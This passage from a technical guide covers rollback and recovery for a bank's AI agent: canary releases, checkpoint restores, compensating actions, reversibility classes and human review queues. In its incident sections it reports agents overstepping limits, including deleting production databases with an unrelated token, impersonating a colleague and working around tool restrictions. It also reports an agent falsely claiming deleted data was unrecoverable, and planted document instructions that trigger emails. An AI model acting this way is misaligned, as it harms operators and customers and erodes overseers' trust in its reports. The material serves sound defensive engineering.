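Engineers call a partial release like this a canary. *Building Customer Support AI Agents at 100M-User Scale* (2026) describes releasing new versions to 1–5% of traffic while watching measures such as the error rate. *When Generic Prompt Improvements Hurt* (2026) recommends 5–10% of traffic for 24 to 48 hours. With the bank's 10,000 runs a day, 5% for one day gives 500 runs, and 10% for two days gives 2,000. The chance of seeing at least one violation depends on how common violations are:

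| True violation rate of the new version | Chance in 500 runs | Chance in 2,000 runs |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 500 | 63% | 98% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 39% | 86% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 5% | 18% |

A canary can therefore catch common faults, but it will usually miss a rare one.

When a violation occurs, a small canary helps show whether the new version caused it. If both versions were equally likely to email customers, a single email would come from the 5% canary only one time in 20, so an email from the canary suggests that the new version is more likely to send them. After a full release, the old version is no longer running alongside the new one, so operators can't make this comparison.

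Graded measures, such as the percentage of alerts completed correctly, need more care because they vary by chance. If version 11 completes 90% of alerts correctly, chance alone would typically move version 12's figure by about 1.3 percentage points on 500 runs, so a five-point drop would stand out but a one-point drop would not. Software that tests each hour's results separately at the usual 5% significance level runs 24 tests a day, and would raise at least one false alarm on 71% of days when nothing was wrong. Lonkar recommends fixed limits or statistical methods designed for repeated checking.

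Small declines can also add up. If the bank tolerates a one-point drop per release, ten releases could lower the score by ten points without triggering a rollback. To prevent this, Lonkar compares important capabilities with a fixed reference version instead of the latest one.

A model-based judge may also overrate the new version, perhaps because it favours the new style. Lonkar simulated 3,000 series of ten updates, with a judge that overrated every update by 0.25 on a scale from 0 to 1. A rule that used the judge's scores as given accepted at least one harmful update in 2,997 series, while a rule that first measured the judge's error on separate cases accepted no harmful updates in any series. The simulation involved no real agent, and the second rule needed thousands of scored cases per update.

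AWS's *AGENTOPS03-BP02 Implement CI/CD pipelines tailored to agentic system deployment (AgentOps)* suggests thresholds for task completion, invented facts and choice of tools. These thresholds apply to averages, so the bank should also trigger a rollback when one of its hard-gate assertions fails.

Runs in progress need different treatment after a violation than in a routine upgrade. Anthropic's *How we built our multi-agent research system* (2025) describes shifting traffic gradually to the new version of its research agents while the old one keeps running. Restate similarly advises letting each run continue on the version that started it. Both practices keep an upgrade from breaking work in progress, but after a violation they would let the faulty version finish its remaining cases. Switching those runs to version 11 halfway is also risky, since their history may refer to tools that version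 11 doesn't have. It is usually safer to stop them, check what they have already done, and start again.

The last step requires each trace to identify the version that produced it. *Towards trustworthy agentic AI* (2026) recommends recording the versions of the model, prompt, tool code and policy in every trace. AWS also advises triggering a rollback before anyone needs one, and its approval guidance calls for a test every quarter. As a drill, the bank could plant a harmless marker in the prompt, memory and cache of a test version, roll that version back, and search for the marker.

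*Evolving Skill Modules under a Fixed Planner* (2026) measures how well rollback works for robots. The experimenters deliberately made new versions of a robot's skills 16% to 36% worse. A check before release rejected anything more than 10% worse, so it unsurprisingly caught all of them and performance never dropped. Rollback could react only after a bad version was in use. The bank has the same problem, since a rollback triggered by an email comes after the customer has received it.

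AWS also sorts changes by risk before release. Minor changes to a prompt's wording, which it says can't materially alter behaviour, need only automated checks. New tools also need a colleague's review, and a technical lead and a business owner must approve a change of model. But it is hard to know which wording changes are minor. Anthropic tested its line about reply length for several weeks before release and found no problem. At the bank, a line about missing records could look just as harmless, so every prompt change should go through a canary.

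### When the old version is no better

Suppose version 12 emails a customer in one run in 500 and version 11 does so in one run in 10,000. The bank can expect these results:

| Response | Forbidden emails per day |
|---|---|
| Version 12 on all traffic | 20 |
| Version 12 on 5%, version 11 on the rest | About 2 |
| Version 11 on all traffic | 1 |
| Either version without any way to send email | 0 |

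Rolling back removes most of the violations, but one tip-off a day is still far too many. Both versions have the same fault, access to email, and version 12 uses it more often. Reducing traffic is even less effective, though it can limit the damage while staff investigate. Removing the email tool is the best response because it works for either version and the bank loses only the agent's ability to write messages. Removing a tool wouldn't help if the fault were a wrong assessment, because the agent needs no special tool to make one.

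The supplier may also have withdrawn the old model. *A Tutorial on Autonomous Fault-Tolerant Control Using Knowledge-Grounded LLM Agents* (2026) warns that cloud models can change without notice, and recommends fixing the model's identifier and logging it with every decision. That makes a change easier to trace, but it can't bring back a withdrawn model. Combining the old prompt with the newest model would create a version nobody has tested. The bank should therefore keep a second model ready, with its own test results, and decide in advance to stop the agent if neither model is available.

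Some violations come from one unusual input. If a customer's document contains a hidden instruction to send an email, version 11 might also send it. Staff can check by replaying the case several times on both versions, using a test email tool that doesn't send anything. If both versions try to email the customer, the bank should isolate the document and fix the control that let its text trigger an email. Automatic rollback also needs a limit. If version 11 commits the same violation after the rollback, the software should stop the agent instead of trying version 10.

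### Restoring a saved run

Many frameworks save an agent's state during a run so that it can continue after a crash or return to an earlier point. This saved state, called a checkpoint, might include the conversation, the results so far and the next step. Restoring a checkpoint affects a single run, whereas rolling back the agent's version affects all future runs.

A restore can help when the run itself went wrong, but the error often comes from something the restore doesn't change. Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, examined 95 failed runs and judged that restoring the agent's state would have been enough in 35. In 56, the fault lay in the plan, the task description or a rule about when to stop, so the agent would have repeated it after a restore. Where they could measure it, the error typically entered about 18% of the way through the run, so the latest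 checkpoint may already contain it. A language model made these judgements from the records, and nobody tested them by rerunning the agents.

The greater danger is that the agent loses its record of something it has done, which can also happen when a killed agent is restarted. If its last checkpoint is from 11:05 and it filed an approved report at 11:06, the restored state shows the report as unfiled, and the agent files it again.

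Ordinary software often prevents repeated requests from being processed twice by attaching a reference number to each one, so that the receiving system can recognise a repeat. A restored agent may rewrite the request with a new number, and the receiving system then treats it as new. In *ACRFence* (Zheng, Yang and colleagues, 2026), all ten restored runs repeated an outside action, compared with none of ten runs without a restore. The paper also surveyed 12 agent frameworks and found none that guaranteed an action would happen only once.

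A framework's documentation may not accurately describe what happens after a restore. *Resume Means Resume* (Khan, 2026) found that CrewAI reran completed work after a restore, even though its documentation says it won't. LangGraph reran work it had recorded as complete when its process was killed.

Changing when the agent saves its state doesn't solve the problem. If it saves after acting, a crash between the two steps can make it repeat the action. If it saves before acting, the restored agent may skip an action it never took. In *Safe to Resume?*, Wu, Li and colleagues (2026) tested both orders on 96 workflows, with a failure placed between the action and the save. Of these, 90 went wrong when the agent saved after acting, and 93 when it saved before.

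The remedy is a log of outside effects that the restore leaves alone. With keys like those SoundGate uses, it could work like this:

```
perform(action):
    key = (case, type of action, revision)   # set by software, not the model
    if log[key] is DONE:      return the saved result and send nothing
    if log[key] is STARTED:   check with the receiving system; send nothing yet
    log[key] = STARTED
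    send the action
    log[key] = DONE, with the result
```

If the agent crashes after filing, the restored run finds the entry marked STARTED, and the software checks the register of submitted reports before doing anything else. The program must check the log and write STARTED in one indivisible step, because otherwise two copies of the agent could each find the entry empty and file the report. Khan found that when several processes resumed the same paused run at once, each could carry out the approved action.

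Some actions have no such convenient key. A second email to a supplier, for example, might be a mistaken repeat or a legitimate new message. ACRFence would have a language model compare each new request with the logged ones. If the meaning is the same, the agent would get the earlier result. If it differs, ACRFence would block the request until someone explicitly starts a new branch of the run. Zheng and colleagues have not yet built the tool, and they acknowledge that the model could misjudge a request, so a fixed key is safer for filings and payments.

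The log should also record each approval the agent has used, because a restored agent may still hold an approval it used before the restore. The agent should also read the case again before acting, because an employee might have closed it since the checkpoint, and even a snapshot of the agent's whole computer doesn't include the bank's case system. In 1,735 test executions, Wu and colleagues found that 67% of restores left out some internal state that the run depended on. Only 2.3% left an outside effect that the agent no longer knew about, but few of the tasks had lasting outside effects. The bank's agent would probably face that problem more often because it files reports.

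A restore leaves the outside effects themselves in place, so any that were wrong still need compensation.

### What to show before service resumes

After an internal model that could work alone for long periods took unwanted actions, OpenAI paused access to it, according to the company's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026). OpenAI turned the failures into new tests, added safeguards, and replayed earlier incidents with the safeguards in place. The safeguards caught considerably more of the unwanted actions, and OpenAI judged the ones they missed to be of low severity. The company then restored limited access.

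The bank should first establish what caused the violation. Staff should keep an exact copy of the faulty version so they can change one part at a time and see whether the violation disappears, much as Anthropic removed lines from its prompt to measure the effect of each. If they can't find the cause, the bank can still resume the read-only work and leave email and filing switched off.

Next, staff need a new test that the faulty version fails. For the customer email, the test would use the original alert, the memory the agent had at the time, and a fake mail server. If the faulty version passes, the test may be missing whatever caused the violation.

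The fixed version should then produce clean replays, and one is rarely enough to show that the fix worked. OpenAI notes that a replay may not repeat the original action, because models behave partly at random and the reconstruction is imperfect. If the faulty version sends the email in 30% of replays, it would pass a single replay 70% of the time but ten in a row only about 3% of the time. If it sends the email in 10% of replays, the bank needs 29 clean replays to bring the chance that a still-faulty version passes them all below 5%.

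After that, the agent can return to limited traffic. These runs follow the trial runs of a half-open breaker and involve real cases, so the bank should keep the email tool disconnected and count any attempt to use it. With 500 runs a day and an original violation rate of one in 500, an unfixed agent would have a 37% chance of getting through the first day without an attempt, and about a 5% chance of getting through three days.

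Finally, a named person has to decide whether to restart the agent. In *AURA*, a named human owns every change that ships. At the bank, the compliance officer and the agent's owner approve a restart together. The compliance officer should see the cause, the test, the replay results and the exact version that will run, and record the decision with that version's identifier. AWS allows automatic approval of low-risk changes when an approver doesn't respond in time. After a forbidden action, an unanswered request should instead go to a named deputy, and the agent should stay off until the approver or deputy answers.

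## Reversing the effects of an action

The effects of a faulty agent's actions can remain after the agent is repaired. A case file may still contain a wrong note, money may be in the wrong account, and a customer may have an email sent in error. Sometimes the operator can restore the affected records exactly. Otherwise, a compensating action may offset the original one but leave a difference, such as a cancellation fee or two extra lines on a bank statement. An effect is irreversible if no available action can restore the earlier state or adequately offset the effect.

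### Three conditions for exact restoration

Waghmare and Sufi (2026), in *Can You Undo It?*, give three conditions for undoing an action exactly:

1. Someone recorded the complete earlier state, in a version history or in a copy made before the action.
2. The person or program making the repair already has the authority to write that state back, without anyone else's help.
3. No outsider has seen, received or acted on the change.

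Suppose the bank's agent lowers a customer's risk rating from "high" to "medium" in the case system. The bank can restore the rating exactly if the system keeps old values, the agent's login can change ratings, and nobody outside the bank has relied on the new rating. An audit log alone would meet only the first condition. If another bank had already accepted a transfer because of the lower rating, restoring the old rating would not reverse that decision.

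Waghmare and Sufi sort tool calls into five classes, each with a suggested policy. The examples here are for the bank:

| Class | Meaning | Example | Suggested policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| R0 | Changes nothing | Look up a transaction | Act freely |
| R1 | Exactly restorable | Change a risk rating after saving the old one | Act, then notify someone |
| R2 | Compensable at a known, limited cost | Book a courier that charges for cancellation | Ask, or use a pre-approved budget |
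| R3 | Hard to recover, because it takes a person, an outside process or unlimited effort | Remove an employee's access | Ask every time |
| R4 | Irreversible | Email a customer | Never act without a person |

Of the 536 tools classified under the scheme, 333 are in R0, the class for tools that change nothing, and 115 are in R4, the irreversible class. R4 contains more than half of the 203 tools that change anything, while only 31 are in the exactly restorable class. The labels are drafts written with AI help, and the counts don't show how often agents use each tool.

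The labels are also open to dispute. Sufi reviewed 150 of the tools with an AI assistant and rated 148 of them. The ratings matched the draft label for 75 tools, were higher for 67 and were lower for six. Sufi approved most of the AI's suggestions in batches, so the review can't establish which labels are right. Many of the differences came from assumptions about whether outsiders might notice a change and who could carry out the recovery. An operator would have to settle both questions for its own systems anyway.

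Sent emails are hard to classify. *Revisable by Design* (Zhai, Li and Wang, 2026) uses a similar scheme but treats a sent email as compensable, because the sender can follow it with a correction. Waghmare and Sufi treat delivery to an outsider as irreversible, because the recipient may already know the contents. The right classification depends on the email. A correction almost completely repairs a wrong meeting time, but it can't make a disclosed secret private again. Software that can't tell which kind of email it has should treat it as irreversible.

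Zhai and colleagues also point out that better tools can reduce these costs, but a better model or planner can't once the agent has acted. A company can add a cancellation function to a service, or move irreversible steps to the end of a task. If an email tool holds every message for ten minutes before sending it, the company can undo the action exactly during that time by deleting the message.

The classes could also help decide when an agent needs approval. Waghmare and Sufi replayed 2,158 recorded runs through a guard that asks for approval before any call in R2 to R4. Once the agent has read data, the guard also treats any call that could send data out as R4, unless the destination is on an approved list. The guard would have paused all 29 successful attacks in which they could identify the harmful action, while a simpler rule based on whether a call reads or writes would have paused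 18. It would have paused the other 11 only because it treats fetching a web page as a possible leak. In 1,209 harmless runs, the guard would have asked for approval 1,904 times, nine more than the simpler rule. The runs came from Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a model from early 2025. Nobody reran the agent with the guard in place, so the replay doesn't show that the guard reduces harm.

### Running the compensations in reverse

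To apply the saga method to an agent, the software has to build the list of compensations during the run:

```
perform(action):
    undo = find_compensation(action)
    if action changes something and undo is missing:
        ask a person before continuing
    add (action, undo, STARTED) to the log
    result = send(action)
    mark the entry DONE and save the result

reverse_all():
    for entry in log, newest first:
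        if entry is STARTED:  find out whether the action happened
        if the action happened:
            run entry.undo, using the saved result
            if it succeeds:  mark the entry COMPENSATED
            else:            mark it STUCK, stop and alert a person
```

The software looks for the compensation before it acts, while it can still decide not to. It saves each action's result because a refund, for example, usually needs the payment's reference number, which doesn't exist until the payment has gone through. It undoes the steps in reverse order because later steps may depend on earlier ones.

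Suppose a company's purchasing agent pays a $2,000 invoice in three steps:

| Step | Action | Compensation | Result of the action |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Mark the invoice as paid, so that nobody else pays it | Mark it as unpaid | Succeeds |
| 2 | Send the supplier $2,000 | Get the $2,000 back | Succeeds |
| 3 | Book delivery of the goods | Cancel the delivery | Fails, because the goods are out of stock |

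The software confirms that step 3 booked nothing and moves back to step 2. It requests a refund of the $2,000, but the supplier refuses. If the software continued to step 1 and marked the invoice as unpaid, another agent could pay the supplier a second time. It should stop at step 2 and let a person record the invoice as paid with a refund outstanding.

Stopping when a compensation fails isn't always right, though. If the agent had booked a flight, a hotel and a car, and the hotel refused to cancel, the software should still cancel the flight. The log therefore needs to record which steps depend on one another. *Robust Agent Compensation (RAC)* (Perera, Hapuarachchi et al., 2026) describes recovery software that stops at the first compensation that fails and returns an error. That would suit the invoice, but it could leave the traveller paying for an unwanted flight.

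Garcia-Molina and Salem recognized in 1987 that a compensating step can fail. They suggested keeping a second version of the step to try next, or having a programmer repair the step so that the saga can continue. For an agent, the programmer's role usually falls to an employee who can telephone the supplier.

Reversing the whole run is also often unnecessary. Zhai and colleagues' method finds the earliest action that conflicts with what the user now wants, undoes that action and everything after it, and keeps everything before it. In 1,008 runs with simulated tools, this produced results about as good as starting again and wasted 14.6 times fewer steps. After a violation, the same approach would keep the agent's correct work from before the first bad step, if someone can identify that step.

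### Where the inverse action comes from

The code above assumes that the software can find a compensation for each action. Five recent systems do this in different ways. SagaLLM (Chang and Geng) and RAC handle general agent tasks. STRATUS (Chen, Pan and colleagues, 2025) repairs faults in cloud services. POLAR (Kang, Cho and colleagues, 2026) checks whether an inverse exists before it allows a call, and Planarian (Guo, Chen and colleagues, 2026) generates one as the call goes through.

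| System | Who or what supplies the inverse | When | What the experiments measured |
|---|---|---|---|
| SagaLLM | A language model | While planning, before the run | Task success, time and tokens, in tests by Perera and colleagues |
| STRATUS | An undo agent with a stack of past actions | During the run | Success at repairing cloud faults |
| RAC | The developer, the tool's maker or a language model | After a failure | Task success, time and tokens |
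| POLAR | People who write a list of inverses for each field of work | Before each call | Task reward |
| Planarian | Software between the agent and the database | At each call | Task quality, speed and overhead |

STRATUS treats each attempted repair as a small transaction. According to Kang and colleagues, it uses a measure of severity to decide whether to keep the repair, and an undo agent reverts any repair it doesn't keep. Chen and colleagues report that STRATUS succeeded at least 1.5 times as often as earlier agents on two sets of cloud-repair problems. That comparison is between whole systems, so it doesn't isolate the effect of undo. Cloud settings are also easier to reverse than payments or messages.

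RAC records every tool call in a log outside the model. When a call fails, it tries again, then looks for another tool, and reverses everything if neither works. It takes the action that undoes each call from the developer's settings if it can, then from an annotation by the tool's maker, and asks a language model only if both are missing. On airline tasks from a benchmark of simulated customer service, RAC and SagaLLM both succeeded 97% of the time, compared with 82% for an ordinary agent. Success included declining a task without leaving side effects.

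A harder test required the agent to book flights for three people. The experimenters made the third booking fail, so the agent had to cancel the first two. RAC managed this in two of three runs, SagaLLM in one and the ordinary agent in none. When Perera and colleagues repeated the test with a stronger reasoning model, GPT-5.4, every system failed all three runs. Three runs are far too few to rank the systems, but none of them reliably cancelled the two bookings. The paper's main claim is that RAC uses fewer tokens on complex problems, but on this one it used about twice as many as SagaLLM.

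The SagaLLM figures should be treated with some caution because Perera and colleagues couldn't get the published code to work and tested their own modified version. In one run without limits, that version kept making new plans and carried out about 34,000 unnecessary compensations. Each compensation is a real action, so software that can reverse actions needs its own limits and circuit breaker.

RAC also has a dangerous default. If it can't find a compensation for a tool, it treats the tool as having no side effects. If an agent sent a forbidden email, RAC would skip it because sending an email has no inverse, and could report a completed rollback even though the customer had the message. Perera and colleagues chose this default because raising an error for every harmless call without an inverse, such as printing text, would disrupt normal work. It would be safer for someone to mark the harmless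 tools and for RAC to treat every other tool without a compensation as irreversible.

POLAR blocks a call unless it can find a good enough way to reverse it. It scores each step of the proposed recovery between 0 and 1, and gives the whole recovery the lowest of those scores. With POLAR's threshold of 0.80, a recovery with steps at 0.99 and 0.81 would pass, but adding one irreversible step would reduce the score to zero. Using the lowest score is sensible because four easy cancellations don't make up for one payment that can't be recovered.

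In tests with six models on three kinds of customer service, POLAR improved the average reward in eight of 18 combinations. It raised four models' airline scores by 0.11 to 0.18, on a scale where a completed task earns 1. But retail scores mostly fell, and one model's score dropped from 0.455 to 0.213. POLAR often blocked returns and exchanges, which are hard to reverse but which customers may legitimately want. A version with almost no usable inverses, which blocked nearly every change, did about as well on airline tasks as the full system, so the gains may come from refusing more calls. Kang and colleagues acknowledge that reward doesn't measure prevented harm.

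Planarian puts a program between the agent and a database. The program saves the affected rows before a change and records which rows the change touched afterwards. It does this in the same database transaction as the change, so every change has the information needed to reverse it. It rejects any call it can't make reversible. To roll back, it reverses the changes from newest to oldest and restores the agent's own files and running programs to the same point. The agent keeps its memory of the failed attempt, so it can avoid repeating it.

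Guo and colleagues report that this added 1% to 3% to completion time in system and database administration. Their largest gain was a score 15 times higher, from an agent that could retry parts of a Mario video game. That is good evidence for letting agents explore, but in production, unlike in a game, customers might see the first attempt.

Ding and colleagues found that only 27 of the 435 works in their survey expose any rollback mechanism, and none reports how often recovery succeeds after corruption or what resources it requires. The mechanisms range from reverting a stored fact to undoing a payment, and even fewer can undo effects outside the system. Ding and colleagues deliberately searched for work on governance and recovery, so a search without that emphasis would probably have found an even smaller share.

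Agents seldom clean up without such help. Wang and colleagues describe a run in which an agent had to ask a colleague, Alex Turner, for a file location over a company's chat system. The agent renamed its own administrator account "Alex Turner", sent the question to somebody else, and waited 81 turns for an answer. It never changed the name back, though doing so would have been easy. Wang and colleagues examined 95 failed runs. Something flagged a problem in 31% of them, but no response removed the faulty state.

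### When a compensation might run twice

A compensating call can time out like any other. If the software requests a $2,000 refund and receives no response, retrying could refund $4,000 in total. A call is idempotent if making it twice has the same effect as making it once. "Mark invoice 88 as unpaid" is idempotent, but "add $2,000 to the account" is not.

A refund request can be safely repeated if it carries a fixed key, such as "refund of payment 5120", and the payment system checks keys. If the system doesn't check them, the software has to look up whether the refund went through before trying again.

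*UndoBench* (2026) compares simple retries, retries with keys, and checking before a retry. In trials where the fault struck before the call had changed anything, simple retries recovered 593 of the 756 tasks that the agent could complete without a fault, and checking first recovered 587 of 759. The small difference isn't surprising, since repeating a call is the right response when the first one did nothing.

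Checking the result before retrying is useful when the first call may have worked. In a task that redirected cloud traffic, the check showed that the new route was in place, so the software didn't resend the request. In a task that renewed a customer's service level, the agent had no way to see the result, so it didn't resend the request either. That would also be right for a refund, but a person would then have to find out whether the customer had been paid.

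### Changes that other people made afterwards

Suppose an agent raises a customer's credit limit from $5,000 to $8,000 by mistake, and an employee later raises it to $9,000 for a good reason. Restoring the old value would erase the employee's decision. A safer compensation includes a condition:

```
set limit = 5000  where customer = 17 and limit = 8000
```

The limit is now $9,000, so this changes nothing, and a person can decide what the limit should be. The condition could still fail to detect the employee's changes if they had raised the limit and then deliberately returned it to $8,000. Checking a version number that increases with every change would detect them.

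Waghmare and Sufi tested ways to undo an agent's edits to text files. When somebody else had edited a file after the agent, restoring the copy saved before the agent's edit erased that person's work in all eight cases. A three-way merge, which compares the saved copy, the agent's version and the current file, removed only the agent's change in the four cases where the later edit was in a separate paragraph. In the other four, both edits were on the same line, and the merge left the file for a person to sort out.

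In a database test, the agent created a table, someone else added a row to it, and the undo deleted the table along with the row. The database then looked as it had before the agent acted, so a test that compared only the starting and final states would have passed. A proper test also has to check that other people's later work is still there.

Even standard undo commands don't always reverse an agent's action. Git, the most widely used system for tracking changes to code, has a command that undoes the latest commit, or saved set of changes. In ordinary cases, it restored everything Waghmare and Sufi measured. But when the agent had committed in the middle of merging two lines of work, the command restored the files but lost the markers that record an unfinished merge. When a colleague had committed after the agent, the command removed the colleague's commit from the history and left the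 agent's in place.

Planarian assumes that nobody else changes the part of the database the agent uses. That is reasonable for a private test database but not for a bank's case system, where employees work on the same records all day. *Task-State Governance* (Yang, Pu and colleagues, 2026) instead describes an interface that shows an outside change as a conflict for the user to resolve. In a study with 37 people, this interface increased their sense of control over recovery and their trust in the agent compared with another interface. Both interfaces showed the same recorded executions, so the study measured perceptions, not whether people repaired more mistakes.

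### Several agents at once

Agents add to the problem because another one can use a wrong result within seconds. Suppose an account holds $100, and agent A credits it with $2,000 by mistake. Agent B sees $2,100 and makes a scheduled payment of $1,500. When A's credit is reversed by the recovery software, the balance becomes

100 + 2,000 − 1,500 − 2,000 = −$1,400.

A saga can leave a customer overdrawn even when every step works as intended. Each step commits separately, so other programs can read a result that the saga later reverses.

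To find such cases, the operator needs a shared log of what each agent read as well as what it changed. RAC works out the order of compensations from a separate log for each agent, so it could miss a second agent that used the first agent's result. Planarian handles one request at a time and doesn't let a copied agent use a database that can't be copied too. These restrictions prevent conflicts between agents that go through Planarian, but they don't apply to employees or programs that access the database directly.

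Before reversing an action, the software should stop other agents from changing the affected records, then read the records' current values. Recovery programs also need to claim each log entry in one indivisible step, as restored agents do, so that two of them don't issue the same refund. The tests by Waghmare and Sufi made one change at a time, so they don't cover these conflicts between programs running at the same time. A company should therefore test its own recovery procedure with several agents running.

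### Two deleted databases

In July 2025, Replit's AI agent deleted Jason Lemkin's records on more than 1,200 executives and claimed they could not be recovered. Lemkin recovered them because Replit had a saved copy and he had the authority to restore it. The agent's claim was no evidence either way, because recovery depends on the copy and the access rights. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, later announced that the service would automatically separate development and production databases.

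In April 2026 a coding agent deleted the production database and backups of PocketOS, which makes software for car-rental firms. According to the company's founder, Jer Crane, the agent was Cursor running Claude Opus 4.6, and it was working in a test environment when it ran into a problem with login details. It found an access token in an unrelated file and used it to delete a storage volume at Railway, the company's hosting provider. The backups were in the same volume as the database, so a single call removed both. The newest copy PocketOS had elsewhere was about three months old, but Railway later recovered the data.

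PocketOS had to depend on another company to restore the data, so Waghmare and Sufi would class such a recovery as "hard" at best. A backup protects against an agent only if the agent's credentials can't delete it. The company should also practise restoring it, since an untested backup may be incomplete.

Restoring a backup also loses the work done since it was made, which averages 12 hours with one backup a day. At the bank, that would be the results of about 5,000 runs, and some of those runs may have filed reports that would be missing from the restored database.

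### Correcting a filing and responding to an email

Most of what the bank's agent writes stays inside the bank, where staff can undo it if the case system keeps old versions. But if the agent files a suspicious activity report without approval, the bank has no authority to remove it from FinCEN's records, and investigators may already have read it.

FinCEN lets banks correct or amend a filed report. A correction fixes wrong information, and an amendment adds facts the bank has since discovered. In either case, the bank completes the whole form again, gives the earlier report's identification number, and describes the changes in the narrative. The form has no option for withdrawing a report, so a correction compensates for the original filing without removing it from the record.

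A person should compare the report with the case before correcting it. If the agent filed an accurate report that a reviewer would have approved, FinCEN needs no correction, though the bank still has to fix the approval gate. If the cash total is wrong, the bank should file a correction. If the customer did nothing suspicious, the bank should ask its lawyers and FinCEN how to proceed, since changing a few figures wouldn't solve the problem. A correction is also a filing, so the agent must not send one without approval.

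The email to the customer is harder to reverse. Some email systems can recall a message, but usually only within one organisation, and a recall doesn't undo the disclosure once the customer has read the message. The usual compensation for a wrong email is a correction, which here could be a second violation. "Please ignore our message about a report" would confirm that the report exists, and a denial could also be a breach. Software that automatically sends an apology after every mistaken email would make the breach worse here.

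Besides contacting FinCEN's lawyers, the bank can limit the damage by blocking further messages, keeping the original email as evidence and watching for attempts to move the money. These steps don't reverse the disclosure, but they may give investigators time to act before the customer does.

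## Queued review of violations by people

If the bank's agent files a wrong report, someone has to decide whether it needs a correction and what to tell FinCEN. A review queue sends such cases to a person, but the agent keeps processing about 417 alerts an hour while they wait, assuming its 10,000 daily runs are spread evenly. The check that adds a violation to the queue therefore also needs to pause some of the agent's work. Anthropic's classifier for escape attempts, for example, ends the task and alerts a person.

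### From the alert to a new test

Suppose that one Tuesday the agent files revision 2 of a suspicious activity report on case 4417, and the filing check finds no recorded approval. The bank's queue might handle the violation like this:

| Time | Stage | What happens |
|---|---|---|
| 16:20 | Capture | Software saves the trace, the agent's version and the filed report |
| 16:21 | Duplicates | Software merges three alerts about the same filing |
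| 16:21 | Severity | Software ranks the case as high, because the report has left the bank |
| 16:25 | Assignment | The compliance officer on duty receives the case |
| 16:50 | Evidence | The officer compares the filing with the case history |
| 17:05 | Decision | A manager confirms having approved revision 2 by telephone, and the officer records that the filing was right but the approval was missing |
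| Wednesday | Repair | The bank adds a note of the call under Wednesday's date, and requires managers to enter approvals before the agent files |
| Thursday | New test | A developer adds a test in which the approval exists only outside the system, and the agent must wait |

If the violation were only queued for review, the agent would process about 310 more alerts before the officer decided, and it could file other reports without approval. A pause on filing would block those reports while still letting the agent read records and write assessments.

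The software should save the evidence immediately, since later runs can change the agent's memory and a rollback can replace its prompt. It should keep the copy where the agent can't edit it. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *From Agent Traces to Trust*, reviewed 71 works on recording what agents do and found little reporting of tamper-protected traces. At the bank the copy is also confidential, because it reveals that a report exists. Only authorised staff should be able to open it, and their alert should contain a case number but no customer's name.

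The software should merge three alerts about one filing into one case, but emails to two customers are two cases even if the same line in the prompt caused both. It can group the two cases so that one person investigates the cause, as long as it keeps both customers on the list for repair.

Severity should depend mainly on the harm that could occur while the case waits. An email to a customer that the check flags with only 60% confidence should come before a definite formatting error. A good starting point is whether the action can be reversed, and a case should move up if the agent can still repeat the action. The reviewer should not have approved the action or written the prompt. If nobody opens the case within a set time, it should pass to a deputy.

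The reviewer needs to see the rule, the action as the receiving system recorded it, and the events that led to the action. Wang and Zhang's survey distinguishes information that influenced a decision from information that supports it. If a customer's document includes the claim that the bank has already approved a filing, that claim may explain why the agent filed, but it doesn't justify the filing. Reviewers can easily confuse the two if their screen lists everything the agent read without showing where each item came from.

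In *Responsible AI Playbook for Agentic AI*, a guide from the evaluation company HoneyHive, Sanjeed prefers a verdict of pass or fail with a short written reason over a score from 1 to 5. The compliance officer should record separately whether the agent may file again. In the telephone case, the filing was correct, but the agent filed without a recorded approval, so it could also file when nobody has approved.

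### What a reviewer can judge and a rule cannot

The telephone approval is an example of a fact that the system did not record. The filing check correctly failed the trace because it had no record of the call, but a person could ask the manager about it.

A reviewer can also notice that the rule is wrong. For example, a check that treats every outside address as a customer's will queue the bank's messages to its own lawyers for review. A reviewer should recognise the error after a few cases and be able to propose a change to the rule. If the only options are "dismiss" and "confirm", reviewers will have to keep dismissing the same error. A second person should have to approve any change, because a tired reviewer has a reason to loosen the rule so that fewer cases reach the queue.

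Reviewers can find some patterns only by comparing cases. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes models that ran commands on a server, submitted sensitive forms, reached data behind a token or a fee, and used link shorteners to get around a limit on a tool. Anthropic's reviewers concluded that most of these were forms of what the company calls persistence, in which a model that can't complete its task works around a restriction instead of stopping. A separate rule against each action would not have changed the training environments that encourage this behaviour. Search Engine Journal reports that Anthropic is fixing or removing those environments, and that many of the cases began with unclear or impossible tasks.

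People can also weigh the interests of those affected. A fake newsletter subscription and a fake tip about a murder both violate a rule against submitting forms, but the fake tip could waste investigators' time or cast suspicion on someone.

A bank's review screen shouldn't let reviewers approve an action that nobody at the bank is allowed to authorize, such as sending a message that reveals a suspicious activity report.

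### How long a case waits

The delay in a queue depends heavily on how close the reviewer is to full capacity. Suppose one reviewer takes five minutes per case on average, and so can handle μ = 12 cases an hour. If λ cases arrive per hour, the average time from arrival to decision is

W = 1 / (μ − λ) hours.

The delay is 1/(12 − 10) = 0.5 hours with 10 arrivals an hour and 1/(12 − 11.5) = 2 hours with 11.5, so a 15% rise in cases makes the delay four times as long.

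| Arrivals per hour | Share of time the reviewer is busy | Average number of open cases | Average time to a decision | One case in 20 takes longer than |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 50% | 1 | 10 minutes | 30 minutes |
| 10 | 83% | 5 | 30 minutes | 1.5 hours |
| 11.5 | 96% | 23 | 2 hours | 6 hours |
| 12 or more | 100% | Keeps growing | Keeps growing | Keeps growing |

This is the standard formula for a queue with a single server. It assumes that cases arrive randomly and independently at a steady average rate, and that review times follow an exponential distribution, with many short reviews and a few long ones. It also assumes that the reviewer takes cases in order and never takes a break. The results are long-run averages, so a reviewer who starts with an empty queue will do better than them at first.

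Real queues will often be worse because violations tend to arrive in bursts and reviewers are not always on duty. One person working eight hours a day can review 96 cases, but 10 arrivals an hour around the clock add up to 240 a day. If the agent emails a customer at 18:00 on a Friday and the reviewer returns at 09:00 on Monday, the case waits 63 hours. A version of the agent that emails 20 customers a day would email about 50 more in that time.

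Adding a second reviewer to share the 11.5 cases an hour cuts the average time to a decision from two hours to about six and a half minutes. Each reviewer would be idle about half the time, which a manager may see as waste, but the idle time keeps the delay short.

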